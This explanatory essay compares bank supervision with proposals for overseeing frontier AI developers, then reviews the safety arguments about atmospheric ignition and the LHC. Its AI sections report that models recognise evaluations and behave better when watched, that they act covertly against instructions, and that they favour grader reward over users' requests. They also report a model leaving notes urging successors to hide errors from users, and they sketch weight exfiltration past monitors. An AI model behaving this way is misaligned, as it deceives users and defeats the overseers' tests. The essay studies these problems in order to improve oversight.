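Some bank regulation applies before a bank fails. Supervisors test how banks would cope with a severe recession, restrict banks whose capital has fallen too low, and keep teams of examiners at the largest ones. These measures don't depend on surviving a failure, so they are an obvious place to look for ways to prevent one that can't be survived. In 2025 and 2026, several people proposed copying them for frontier AI, and two developers began to let outside evaluators in.

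### The American stress test of 2009

In early 2009 investors could not tell which of the big American banks were solvent. The Federal Reserve and other regulators examined the 19 largest, which held about two-thirds of the banking system's assets, and estimated what each would lose over two years if the recession was worse than most forecasters expected. In their adverse scenario, unemployment averaged 8.9% in 2009 and 10.3% in 2010, and house prices fell 22% in the first year. (In the event, unemployment averaged 9.3% and 9.6%, and house prices fell much less.)

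The regulators published the results bank by bank in May. They projected losses of about $600 billion, including some $185 billion on home loans. Projected loan losses were 9.1% of the amount lent, more than American banks had suffered in any two years since 1921. Ten of the 19 banks were short of capital and had six months to raise a total of about $75 billion, including $34 billion for Bank of America.

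Most of the ten large banks that lacked capital raised it from investors, who now had figures they believed. The Treasury had promised to supply whatever the banks could not raise, but only GMAC, a car-finance company, needed the money. Without that promise, announcing the shortfalls might have started the runs that regulators were trying to prevent. Stress tests let regulators act before a bank fails, but publishing a bad result is safe only if somebody can afford to fix the problem.

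### From a recession to a capital ratio

The Fed now repeats the exercise every year. Its staff write a scenario, which sets paths for 28 variables such as unemployment, share prices and interest rates. Under the Fed's published policy, unemployment in the severe scenario rises by three to five percentage points and reaches at least 10%, roughly as in the worst recessions since the Second World War. Loss models then estimate how much banks would lose in that scenario. Analysts fit these models to past data, for example on how many mortgage borrowers defaulted when unemployment rose and house prices fell.

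Take an invented bank with capital of £40 million and risk-weighted assets of £400 million, a ratio of 10%:

| Loans | Amount, £ million | Loss rate in the scenario | Loss, £ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | 300 | 3% | 9 |
| Company loans | 200 | 6% | 12 |
| Credit cards | 50 | 18% | 9 |
| Total | 550 | | 30 |

If the bank earns £14 million before these losses, its capital falls by £16 million, leaving £24 million, or 6% of risk-weighted assets. The minimum is 4.5%, so the bank passes.

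A reverse stress test runs the calculation backwards. The bank reaches the minimum when its capital falls to £18 million, which takes losses of £36 million. Mortgage losses of 5% instead of 3% would be enough. The managers then have to explain what could cause such losses, whether they would notice in time, and what they could do about them. Britain's regulator has required banks to run these tests since 2010.

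A reverse test doesn't require a precedent for the failure or an estimate of its probability. Managers who think their bank can't fail must still describe how it would. They can evade the exercise by choosing a disaster so far-fetched that nobody would prepare for it, and they will miss any route to failure that they have not imagined. Even so, the method suits terminal risks unusually well. A developer could start from a permanent loss of control and list what would have to go wrong first. For example, a model might copy its weights to an outside computer, the monitors might miss it, and the copies might be impossible to find. Staff could test each step separately and harmlessly. Making such a list would give them reason to test assumptions like OpenAI's mistaken belief in September 2026 that a model in training could not reach the internet.

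### Intervening at fixed capital levels

Stress tests inform supervisors, who may still hesitate. After the costly delays of the 1980s, Congress reduced their discretion. Under a 1991 law, falling capital ratios trigger a set sequence of interventions known as prompt corrective action. A simplified version of the current thresholds looks like this:

| Category | Total capital, % of risk-weighted assets | Core capital, % of total assets | What happens |
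|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10 or more | 5 or more | No restrictions |
| Adequately capitalised | 8 or more | 4 or more | Limits on raising deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8 | Below 4 | A plan to restore capital, usually within 45 days, limits on growth and no dividends |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6 | Below 3 | Stronger measures, such as a forced share sale or new managers |
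| Critically undercapitalised | No separate threshold | Tangible equity of 2 or less | A receiver or conservator, normally within 90 days |

A bank falls into a lower category if it misses either ratio. Two more ratios, for higher-quality capital, work the same way. Regulators normally have to take over a bank while it still has some capital on paper, to limit the loss to the deposit insurance fund.

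The rule is triggered by a fall in capital, which often comes too late. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2011 that banks had caused the fund heavy losses despite the rule, because capital lags behind other signs of trouble. Silicon Valley Bank counted as well capitalised until its last week.

### Does closer supervision make banks safer?

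It is hard to measure whether examiners do any good, because they spend more time on risky banks and a simple comparison would make supervision look harmful. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, then economists at the New York Fed, found a way around this problem in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020).

The Fed divides the United States into twelve districts. The economists used records of supervisors' hours to show that the largest banks in each district receive extra attention, even after allowing for size, complexity and risk. A bank with $20 billion in assets might be one of the largest in a district of small banks but not in New York. The economists matched banks near the top of their district by size with similar banks that ranked lower in another, so that the main difference between them was how closely supervisors watched them.

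The more closely watched banks had safer loans and steadier results, and suffered less when the whole industry did badly, without growing more slowly or earning less. This is better evidence for supervision than the studies of the Core Principles, though leading banks in a district may differ from the banks they were matched with in ways the data don't capture. The evidence also covers ordinary banking risks and compares more supervision with less. Extra attention can't help if nobody acts on the problems it reveals, as with the 31 findings still open when Silicon Valley Bank failed.

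### The influence of past crises

Stress tests estimate future losses using models built on past data. From 2002, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two American mortgage companies, had to pass an official stress test. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), by Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen, found that the regulator had estimated its model of mortgage defaults on data from before 1997 and never updated it, although lending changed a great deal in the following decade. The test's scenario also assumed too mild a fall in house prices. The government took over both companies in September 2008.

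The Fed made a different mistake in its severe scenario for 2022, which assumed that short-term interest rates would stay close to zero, as they do in most recessions. Rates rose by more than four percentage points that year, which ruined Silicon Valley Bank. The bank did not have to take the test, but it might well have passed, because the scenario's low rates would have protected the value of its bonds.

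Regulators can replace a scenario or re-estimate a model after an error like this. A stress test for AI would have no earlier catastrophes to estimate losses from, so its designers could copy the scenarios and drills but not the loss models.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside banks as the precedent for the first step of his plan to slow AI development. Each frontier company would give a team of outsiders lasting access similar to an employee's. The team would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how they were trained. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the technical case for this. Tests on a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach, because it arose much earlier in development.

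Anthropic let six people from METR into the company in October 2026. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, they have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but may not see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, though it can redact narrowly defined information. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate.

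Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, made a similar promise in September. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms are tighter. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access from early December, which it says is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms, which let it publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz, a blogger, was pleased with the choice of evaluators but thought the agreements fell well short of Altman's pledge.

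| | American bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who lets them in | The law | The company | The company, which also approves the staff |
| Access | The bank's records and staff | Similar to internal risk assessors, with some exclusions | Selected models, tests and records |
| Publication | Findings normally secret | Public, with narrow redactions | Public, with redactions, and nothing about internal-only models |
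| Power to order changes | Yes | No | No |

The AI arrangements are better than bank examination at making findings public, since the public learned of Silicon Valley Bank's unresolved findings only after it had failed. But the ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious gap, because such a model led the July attack. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them, but outsiders would not know whether the committee had reason to act.

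Critics also want evaluators to see more of a company's everyday internal communication. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complaining that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

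### Examiners with legal powers

Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, would go further and give government examiners a permanent place in each frontier company, starting when it designs a model. A new federal office would write binding rules, and examiners could force a company to correct its faults. Senior examiners would move to another company every three years so that they don't grow too close to the people they supervise. One American bank regulator allows five years, but Hughes thinks AI changes too quickly for that.

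Hughes's examiners would also run stress tests. A company's staff would face a scenario they had not seen before, such as an AI system gaining control of a power grid or a payment network, and would have to show that they could override the system or shut it down. Hughes compares this with the Fed's stress tests, which he says use secret scenarios so that banks can't rehearse. The Fed publishes its scenario before the results, but it tests the balance sheet that a bank had at the end of the previous year, so it is too late for the bank to rearrange its loans. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to disclose its loss models as well and to take public comments on future scenarios, which would make the results easier for banks to predict and manage.

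Congress has not created the office. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that OpenAI partly supports, would instead require the largest developers to hire government-approved evaluators. Hughes objects that companies would pay their own evaluators, as issuers of mortgage securities paid the credit-rating agencies before 2008.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, now also proposes a law covering risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, the general pace of development, and speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without human control. By the time he published this outline in November, Anthropic had privately shown lawmakers a draft bill, which then leaked. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) says the draft would have overridden state disclosure laws, let companies pay their evaluators, and set such a high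 bar for blocking a dangerous model that critics doubted anyone would ever use the power. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the bill.

### A self-regulator for AI

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a different institution, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body that American stockbrokers fund and that polices them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes the plan. Developers would submit frontier models up to thirty days before release, and the new body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. The scheme would be voluntary at first. Once it had been shown to work, passing the tests could become a condition of releasing a model in the United States.

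Lawfare's *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* argues that a company that spends longer on safety loses customers and investors to its rivals, so a common rule would help every company. An industry-funded body could also pay market wages, which government agencies can't, and developers could second staff to help write its audit rules. The article concedes that the industry might capture such a body, but points out that technology companies already influence policy through hidden lobbying.

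*We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, is more critical. It notes that Hassabis would let developers help design the first tests, and that the body would write independent ones only "eventually". FINRA's record is also discouraging. The law professor Andrew Tuch read all its disciplinary cases from 2008 to 2013 and found that it had punished only eighteen investment bankers, none of them for advising on a public merger or a registered share offering.

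Ramzanali and Lenhart quote a Roosevelt Institute critique by Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, who drew on past financial crises to conclude that self-regulation can be "a small part of a broader regulatory framework" but cannot replace one. To the extent that FINRA works, it does so because Congress passed the laws it enforces and the SEC oversees its decisions. An AI body would have no such laws to enforce and no agency overseeing its decisions unless Congress acted first.

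The SEC's experience is the best warning against relying on voluntary supervision. From 2004 the agency supervised the largest American investment banks, including Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, under a programme the banks could choose to join. When its chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme in September 2008, he said recent months had made it clear that "voluntary regulation does not work".

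In July the White House, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent involved, was considering a plan based on FINRA. By autumn it had turned to something weaker, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the companies promised internal controls, a team to check the controls, outside auditors, and a committee of independent directors to see that managers fix what the auditors find. The accord has no enforcement mechanism. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a federal task force must report on the risks of AI within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, which means by about the start of February 2027. At the beginning of December 2026, a FINRA for AI was still only a proposal.

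### Regulating companies instead of models

Bank supervisors examine a whole bank, including its managers and computer systems, rather than approve each loan. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) want AI law to work the same way. It would apply to any company that spent more than a certain amount a year on AI research or computing power, whatever models it built.

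They object mainly to rules that apply to a model once its training has used a given amount of computing power. OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, less than three weeks before California's governor vetoed a bill with such a threshold. The bill would almost certainly not have covered this small model, yet it beat many larger ones at coding because it used more computing power to work through each question. The threshold is also hard to define. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the computing power used to generate artificial training data. Each answer gives developers a way to keep a model just under the threshold. Mehta's main measure of risk, which starts from training compute, has the same problem.

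A rule about companies also covers what happens before release. The July breach involved agents that OpenAI was testing internally, and an examiner responsible for the whole company could have asked why the tests had weaker safeguards than the public product. But the threshold measures money instead of danger. If a cheap method made dangerous models possible, a small company could use it without supervision, and one exception might be enough to cause a terminal failure. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply in part that only five to ten American firms currently build at the frontier, and that an early purpose of regulation is to find out where the dangers are.

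California's Senate Bill 53 already combines the two approaches. Its heaviest duties apply to companies that have trained a model above a computing threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. No federal law has adopted a threshold based on the company alone.

### Who could stop a release?

A bank supervisor can forbid a bank from growing. In 2018 the Fed capped Wells Fargo's assets after a scandal over fake customer accounts, and it kept the cap for seven years. None of the evaluators now inside AI companies has comparable power. They can tell the company and often the public that a model is dangerous, but the company decides what to do next.

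The American government has shown that it can stop an AI release very quickly without any examiners. Ramzanali and Lenhart recount that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal talks. But the government relied on laws written for another purpose, and companies could not know in advance what would satisfy it.

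The two arrangements would be more useful together, because evaluators have the information and officials have the power to act on it. Prompt corrective action shows one way to connect them. It sets a published threshold and a consequence that follows unless somebody justifies an exception. Hassabis's plan would come close if passing the test became compulsory, but it would apply at release. A model that could escape its developer's control might do so months earlier, during training or internal use, so at least some thresholds would have to apply before release.

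### What examiners can measure

Setting a threshold requires a number, and frontier AI has few that everyone accepts. METR's work at Anthropic illustrates the difficulty. Over eleven weeks, separately from the embedded programme, its researchers studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on a capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. Employees who used the most capable internal model thought it made them about twelve times as productive, but that figure came from informal polls and interviews.

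Readers can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative about risk. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that the details would show other companies how to go faster and so increase the danger. Openness does carry that risk, and bank supervisors face a milder version when publishing a bank's weaknesses could start a run. They deal with it by giving the confidential information to a public authority with power to act, and METR is not such an authority.

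Anthropic also had its own version of a capital trigger, an early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The public report had put the acceleration from AI below a factor of two. Brinsa's commentary on the dispute, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), explains that the private version was less certain, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate.

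Banks also argue about results close to a threshold, but the law defines a capital ratio, auditors check it, and regulators enforce the consequence. Anthropic, by contrast, wrote the definition, made the first measurement and decides what follows from it. METR's review adds an outside check on the measurement, and without it the public would not have known that the result was open to dispute.

### When a model recognises a test

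Examiners of AI models have a problem that bank examiners do not, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models a thousand prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which came from tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Developers have released much more capable models since.

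Bronson Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) that recognising a test affected how OpenAI's o3 model behaved. They trained the model not to act covertly against its instructions, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. When the researchers manipulated this reasoning, the model acted covertly less often if it believed it was being tested and more often if it did not. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model getting better at recognising tests.

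Evidence from 2026 suggests the same. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes further work with OpenAI in which, as training went on, models increasingly favoured what a grader would reward over what users had asked for. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* cites OpenAI's finding that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising its successors to hide errors from users. METR and Redwood had relied on that model to read most of the transcripts from the July breach.

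A simple calculation shows how much this weakens a clean record. Suppose that a model misbehaves in a share p of real tasks, recognises a share d of tests, and always behaves well in those it recognises. The tests then show a rate of p × (1 − d). As with loans that have never defaulted, 3,000 independent tests without a failure put an upper limit of about 0.1% on the rate that the tests show, with 95% confidence. The limit on the real rate is that figure divided by 1 − d:

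| Share of tests the model recognises | Upper limit on misbehaviour in real use |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 99% | 10% |
| All | No limit |

More tests of the same kind don't solve this, because a model that recognises all of them would pass any number. The examiner also needs to know d, and a model that hides its reasoning could hide d too.

Banks have gamed their examiners in a different way, by understating risk. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, by Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, examines German banks that used their own models to calculate capital requirements. The banks' estimates of loan default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point too low. Yet the banks charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk and left it out of the figures they gave regulators.

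In that case people gamed the measure, but the loans themselves didn't change because someone was examining them. An examiner could pull a sample of files, and within a few years the defaults showed who had been too optimistic. If an AI model recognises tests and behaves differently during them, even an honest developer can report a completely wrong result. The correction may also come too late if the model behaves well until it can do something irreversible.

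Embedded evaluators can reduce the problem by reviewing work that models did outside tests. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models have tried to undermine controls during internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. This resembles reading a bank's loan files instead of its summary of them. Goodfire's researchers will study what happens inside the models during training, which might reveal that a model believes it is being tested even if it never writes this down. Neither method has been shown to work against a model that is trying to deceive, and a cautious model might treat all its work as a possible test. It would then behave well while it was unsure, and examiners would learn little about what it would do once it was certain it was not being tested.

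Examiners could also test the safeguards rather than rely on the model's good behaviour. In a drill like the one Hughes proposes, people or other AI systems could act as a model trying to escape while the company's staff tried to detect and stop them. METR has already done something similar with OpenAI's monitors. The model under suspicion takes no part, so it cannot spoil the test by behaving well. But a pass is informative only if the stand-ins attack at least as skilfully as the model would, which becomes harder to ensure as models become more capable than the people who test them.

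## Decisions made when no error could be afforded: atmospheric ignition and particle colliders

On at least two occasions, physicists have had to decide whether to run an experiment that might conceivably have destroyed the world. Capital, insurance and inquiries would have been no use afterwards, so the decision had to rest on what the physicists could establish beforehand. They relied on a calculation before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, and mostly on a record of similar events in nature before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008.

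### Could a bomb ignite the air?

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the whole atmosphere, as Wiescher and Langanke (2024) recount in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. Air is mostly nitrogen. If the bomb made it hot enough, pairs of nitrogen nuclei might fuse and release energy, which would heat the air around them and spread the reaction.

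Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes an interview with Hans Bethe about whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the Los Alamos laboratory, took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile Bethe, who later led the bomb project's theoretical division, worked through the physics and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". Edward Teller later gave the problem to Emil Konopinski at Los Alamos for a more thorough calculation.

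The publicly available version is report LA-602, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It dates from August 1946, a year after the first test, and it is unclear how closely it matches the earlier work.

A fire in the air can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the hot air loses it. The energy gained each second, per nitrogen nucleus, is

gain = ½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × 17.7 MeV

N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre, v is the speed at which two nuclei approach each other, and σ is the size of one nucleus as a target for the other. The brackets indicate an average over all speeds in the hot gas. The last figure is the energy from one reaction, in millions of electronvolts. The half is there because each reaction uses two nuclei.

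Nobody had measured σ for nitrogen, so in their most pessimistic case the three physicists assumed that any two nuclei that met would react, even at speeds where their electric charges would normally keep them apart. They also assumed that all the energy stayed where the reaction released it.

Energy is lost mainly as light, which electrons in a very hot gas radiate as they swerve past nuclei. The light escapes because air is transparent. The physicists divided the energy losses by the gains to get a safety factor, and a fire could spread only if this factor fell below 1. The factor dropped as the temperature rose, but its lowest value was about 1.6, at slightly over 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that losses to radiation "always overcompensate the gains due to the reactions".

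No bomb could have heated enough air to that temperature anyway. The reaction needed a ball of air roughly 60 metres in radius. By the report's figures, heating it would have required completely fissioning more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium, whereas the bomb in the first test fissioned about a kilogram. In a larger fireball, the light would also collide with electrons on its way out and carry off even more of the electrons' energy.

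The three physicists still acknowledged that a more complicated kind of burning might sustain itself, and they recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could burn in this way. Even if seawater contained twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as it does, igniting it would take a bomb of 20 million megatons.

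### Three in a million, or one in three million

The people known to have checked the calculation all worked on the bomb. Bethe said that Compton, who was senior to most of them, never saw Bethe's figures or Konopinski's better ones.

Compton is also the source of the only probability in the story. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published a magazine interview with him. As Nautilus reports it, Compton had decided that the project should go ahead only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. Horgan gives the figure as slightly less than one in three million and treats it as the result of a calculation. The two versions differ by a factor of nine, and also in whether the figure was a limit set in advance or an estimate. Bethe later said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been no chance at all. LA-602 doesn't settle the matter, because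 it contains a safety factor but no probability.

If Compton did set a limit of three in a million, it was over 300 times stricter than the annual one-in-a-thousand standard for bank capital, and it applied to a single test. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk at that limit would still have meant about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting anyone born later. No government or public body is known to have approved the limit.

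Bethe (1946) called public concern about such chain reactions "very well taken" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, but in 1991 he called the idea "absolute nonsense". He may have been right both times, since a question can deserve a careful answer even if the answer is a firm no.

### The bomb that was twice as big as expected

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

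In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg use the Castle Bravo test to show that skilled physicists can get a calculation badly wrong even when they know the stakes are high. They repeat the usual explanation that the designers overlooked the contribution of lithium-7, the more common form of lithium in the fuel.

That explanation now appears to be wrong. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, report that modern Los Alamos computer models give lithium-7 only a minor role in the explosion. Livermore's own models gave similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the designers misjudged how materials behave under extreme pressure, but they think the real reason may never be fully understood. The designers still made an error, and a false explanation of it persisted even in Los Alamos's internal documents. This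 strengthens the case for doubting expert calculations, although the lithium-7 explanation can no longer serve as the example. It is also discouraging for anyone who hopes an inquiry will find the cause of a failure, because Los Alamos had its own records and decades to study them.

The designers' estimate of Bravo's yield was wrong by a factor of 2.5, more than the factor of 1.6 in the ignition report. That comparison is too alarming on its own, because the bomb designers were trying to predict the yield accurately, while Konopinski and his colleagues exaggerated every danger they were unsure about. The factor of 1.6 also applied only at a temperature that no bomb could reach. But people can exaggerate only the dangers they have thought of. Even if Bravo's designers had added a margin for each uncertainty they knew about, they might still have missed the one that made their estimate wrong.

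### Collisions that have already happened

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, smashes protons together at almost the speed of light. Before it opened, critics worried about three kinds of disaster:

- The collisions might tip empty space into a more stable state, and the change would spread at the speed of light.
- They might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself.
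- They might create a microscopic black hole that would slowly swallow the Earth.

Nobody could calculate these risks as directly as the loss of heat from air, because they depended on physics that the collider was meant to explore. The safety review by Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, therefore starts from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that hit the Earth all the time. A cosmic ray with an energy of at least 10¹⁷ electronvolts produces a collision at least as energetic as the LHC's. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of them strike each square centimetre every second. The rest is multiplication:

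5 × 10⁻¹⁴ per cm² per second × 5 × 10¹⁸ cm² × 1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²² collisions

The LHC's two largest detectors were expected to record about 2 × 10¹⁷ collisions over their lifetimes. Cosmic rays had already caused more than a hundred thousand times that many collisions on Earth, and about a billion times that many on the Sun, at energies as high as the LHC's or higher.

This record is clean, like that of a loan portfolio without defaults, and the same formula gives an upper limit on the risk. With 95% confidence, a hundred thousand trials without a disaster put the risk from the whole programme below about one in 33,000. That limit is still ten times the one attributed to Compton. The Sun's billion trials lower the limit to about one in 300 million, and the other visible stars lower it much further.

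The record of natural collisions is good evidence about artificial ones only to the extent that the two are alike, and an important difference is how fast their products move. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so whatever the collision creates keeps moving very fast and might pass straight through the Earth. The LHC's beams meet head-on, so their collisions could create something slow enough to stay in the Earth.

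The Earth's survival is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however rare such planets are. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when RHIC, an earlier American collider, had been running for five years on a safety report that overlooked it. They corrected for this bias by considering when the Earth formed. If planets were often destroyed, most observers would live on ones that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion a year.

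Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano dealt with both problems for black holes in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008). Ord and colleagues admire the way their argument works in layers:

1. Several physical theories imply that a microscopic black hole would decay almost at once.
2. If it didn't, it would probably keep an electric charge, because it could shed the charge only through physics much like that which makes black holes decay. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, which are still here.
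3. If it was both stable and neutral, it would either grow too slowly to matter during the Earth's natural life, or fast enough to destroy very dense stars. White dwarfs and neutron stars can stop even a fast, neutral black hole, and astronomers can see old ones that have survived.

The third layer fills the gap left by the difference in speed. It also largely avoids the distortion, because people on Earth would still be here to notice if white dwarfs elsewhere were disappearing.

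An argument like this needs a natural process that is at least as severe as the planned one, has happened many times, and would have left visible damage if it were dangerous. The argument has to be repeated for each bigger machine. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, repeated it for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy. A cosmic ray would need roughly fifty times as much energy to match that collider as to match the LHC, and such rays are much rarer.

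The review process was weaker than the argument. Four of the five reviewers worked at CERN, and one of them was Mangano, whose study they relied on. *The Black Hole Case*, a legal analysis from 2009, points out that he and Giddings gave the study to the review group but did not show it to other physicists or the public at the time. The study's argument ultimately rested on eight white dwarfs. The reviewers stated their conclusion more strongly than the study had, and a CERN committee then described their work as "proof".

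### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord and colleagues ask what anyone should believe after reading a safety report of this kind. Suppose the report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance if its argument is sound, and arguments sometimes have mistakes in them. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

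Say there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The first term is about one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Changing the inputs shows which of them matter:

| Estimate in the report | Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed | Overall risk |
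|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | About 1 in 500 million |

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. Nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake, so lowering such an estimate further makes almost no difference to how safe we should think the experiment is.

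The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and hospital staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong. Physicists may be more careful, but a long argument gives them more chances to make a mistake. One of the safety arguments for RHIC put the risk below two in a billion a year, but it had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing at least one.

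A second independent argument reduces the overall risk much more than a lower estimate from the first. If each argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the overall risk in the example falls back to about two in a billion. This is why the layers of argument in the black-hole study are valuable. Ord and colleagues also recommend having other people repeat the calculations, and having a "red team" try to show that the danger is real while a "blue team" assesses it.

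The weak point is that nobody knows how to estimate the risk if the argument is flawed. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the overall risk of a disaster that kills everyone would have to stay below 1.5 in ten million. Even if the chance of a flaw were one in 10,000, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they thought nobody had justified a figure that low.

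A physicist could reply that 0.15% is far too high. A mistake in a proof that black holes are harmless doesn't make black holes more likely to appear, and under Einstein's theory of gravity the LHC couldn't make them at all. That reply seems strong for the LHC, but it is a separate argument that somebody has to make and somebody else has to check. The formula is therefore useful even to people who reject the numbers.

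### Learning without a catastrophe

Most technologies can't be checked against a well-understood formula or a billion natural trials. Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse, in *Averting Catastrophe* (1986), studied how Americans had handled several of these, including toxic chemicals, nuclear reactors and genetic engineering. They found that regulators had used a more careful version of trial and error: they took strict precautions at the start, tested the most worrying possibilities first, and then relaxed or tightened the rules as they learned.

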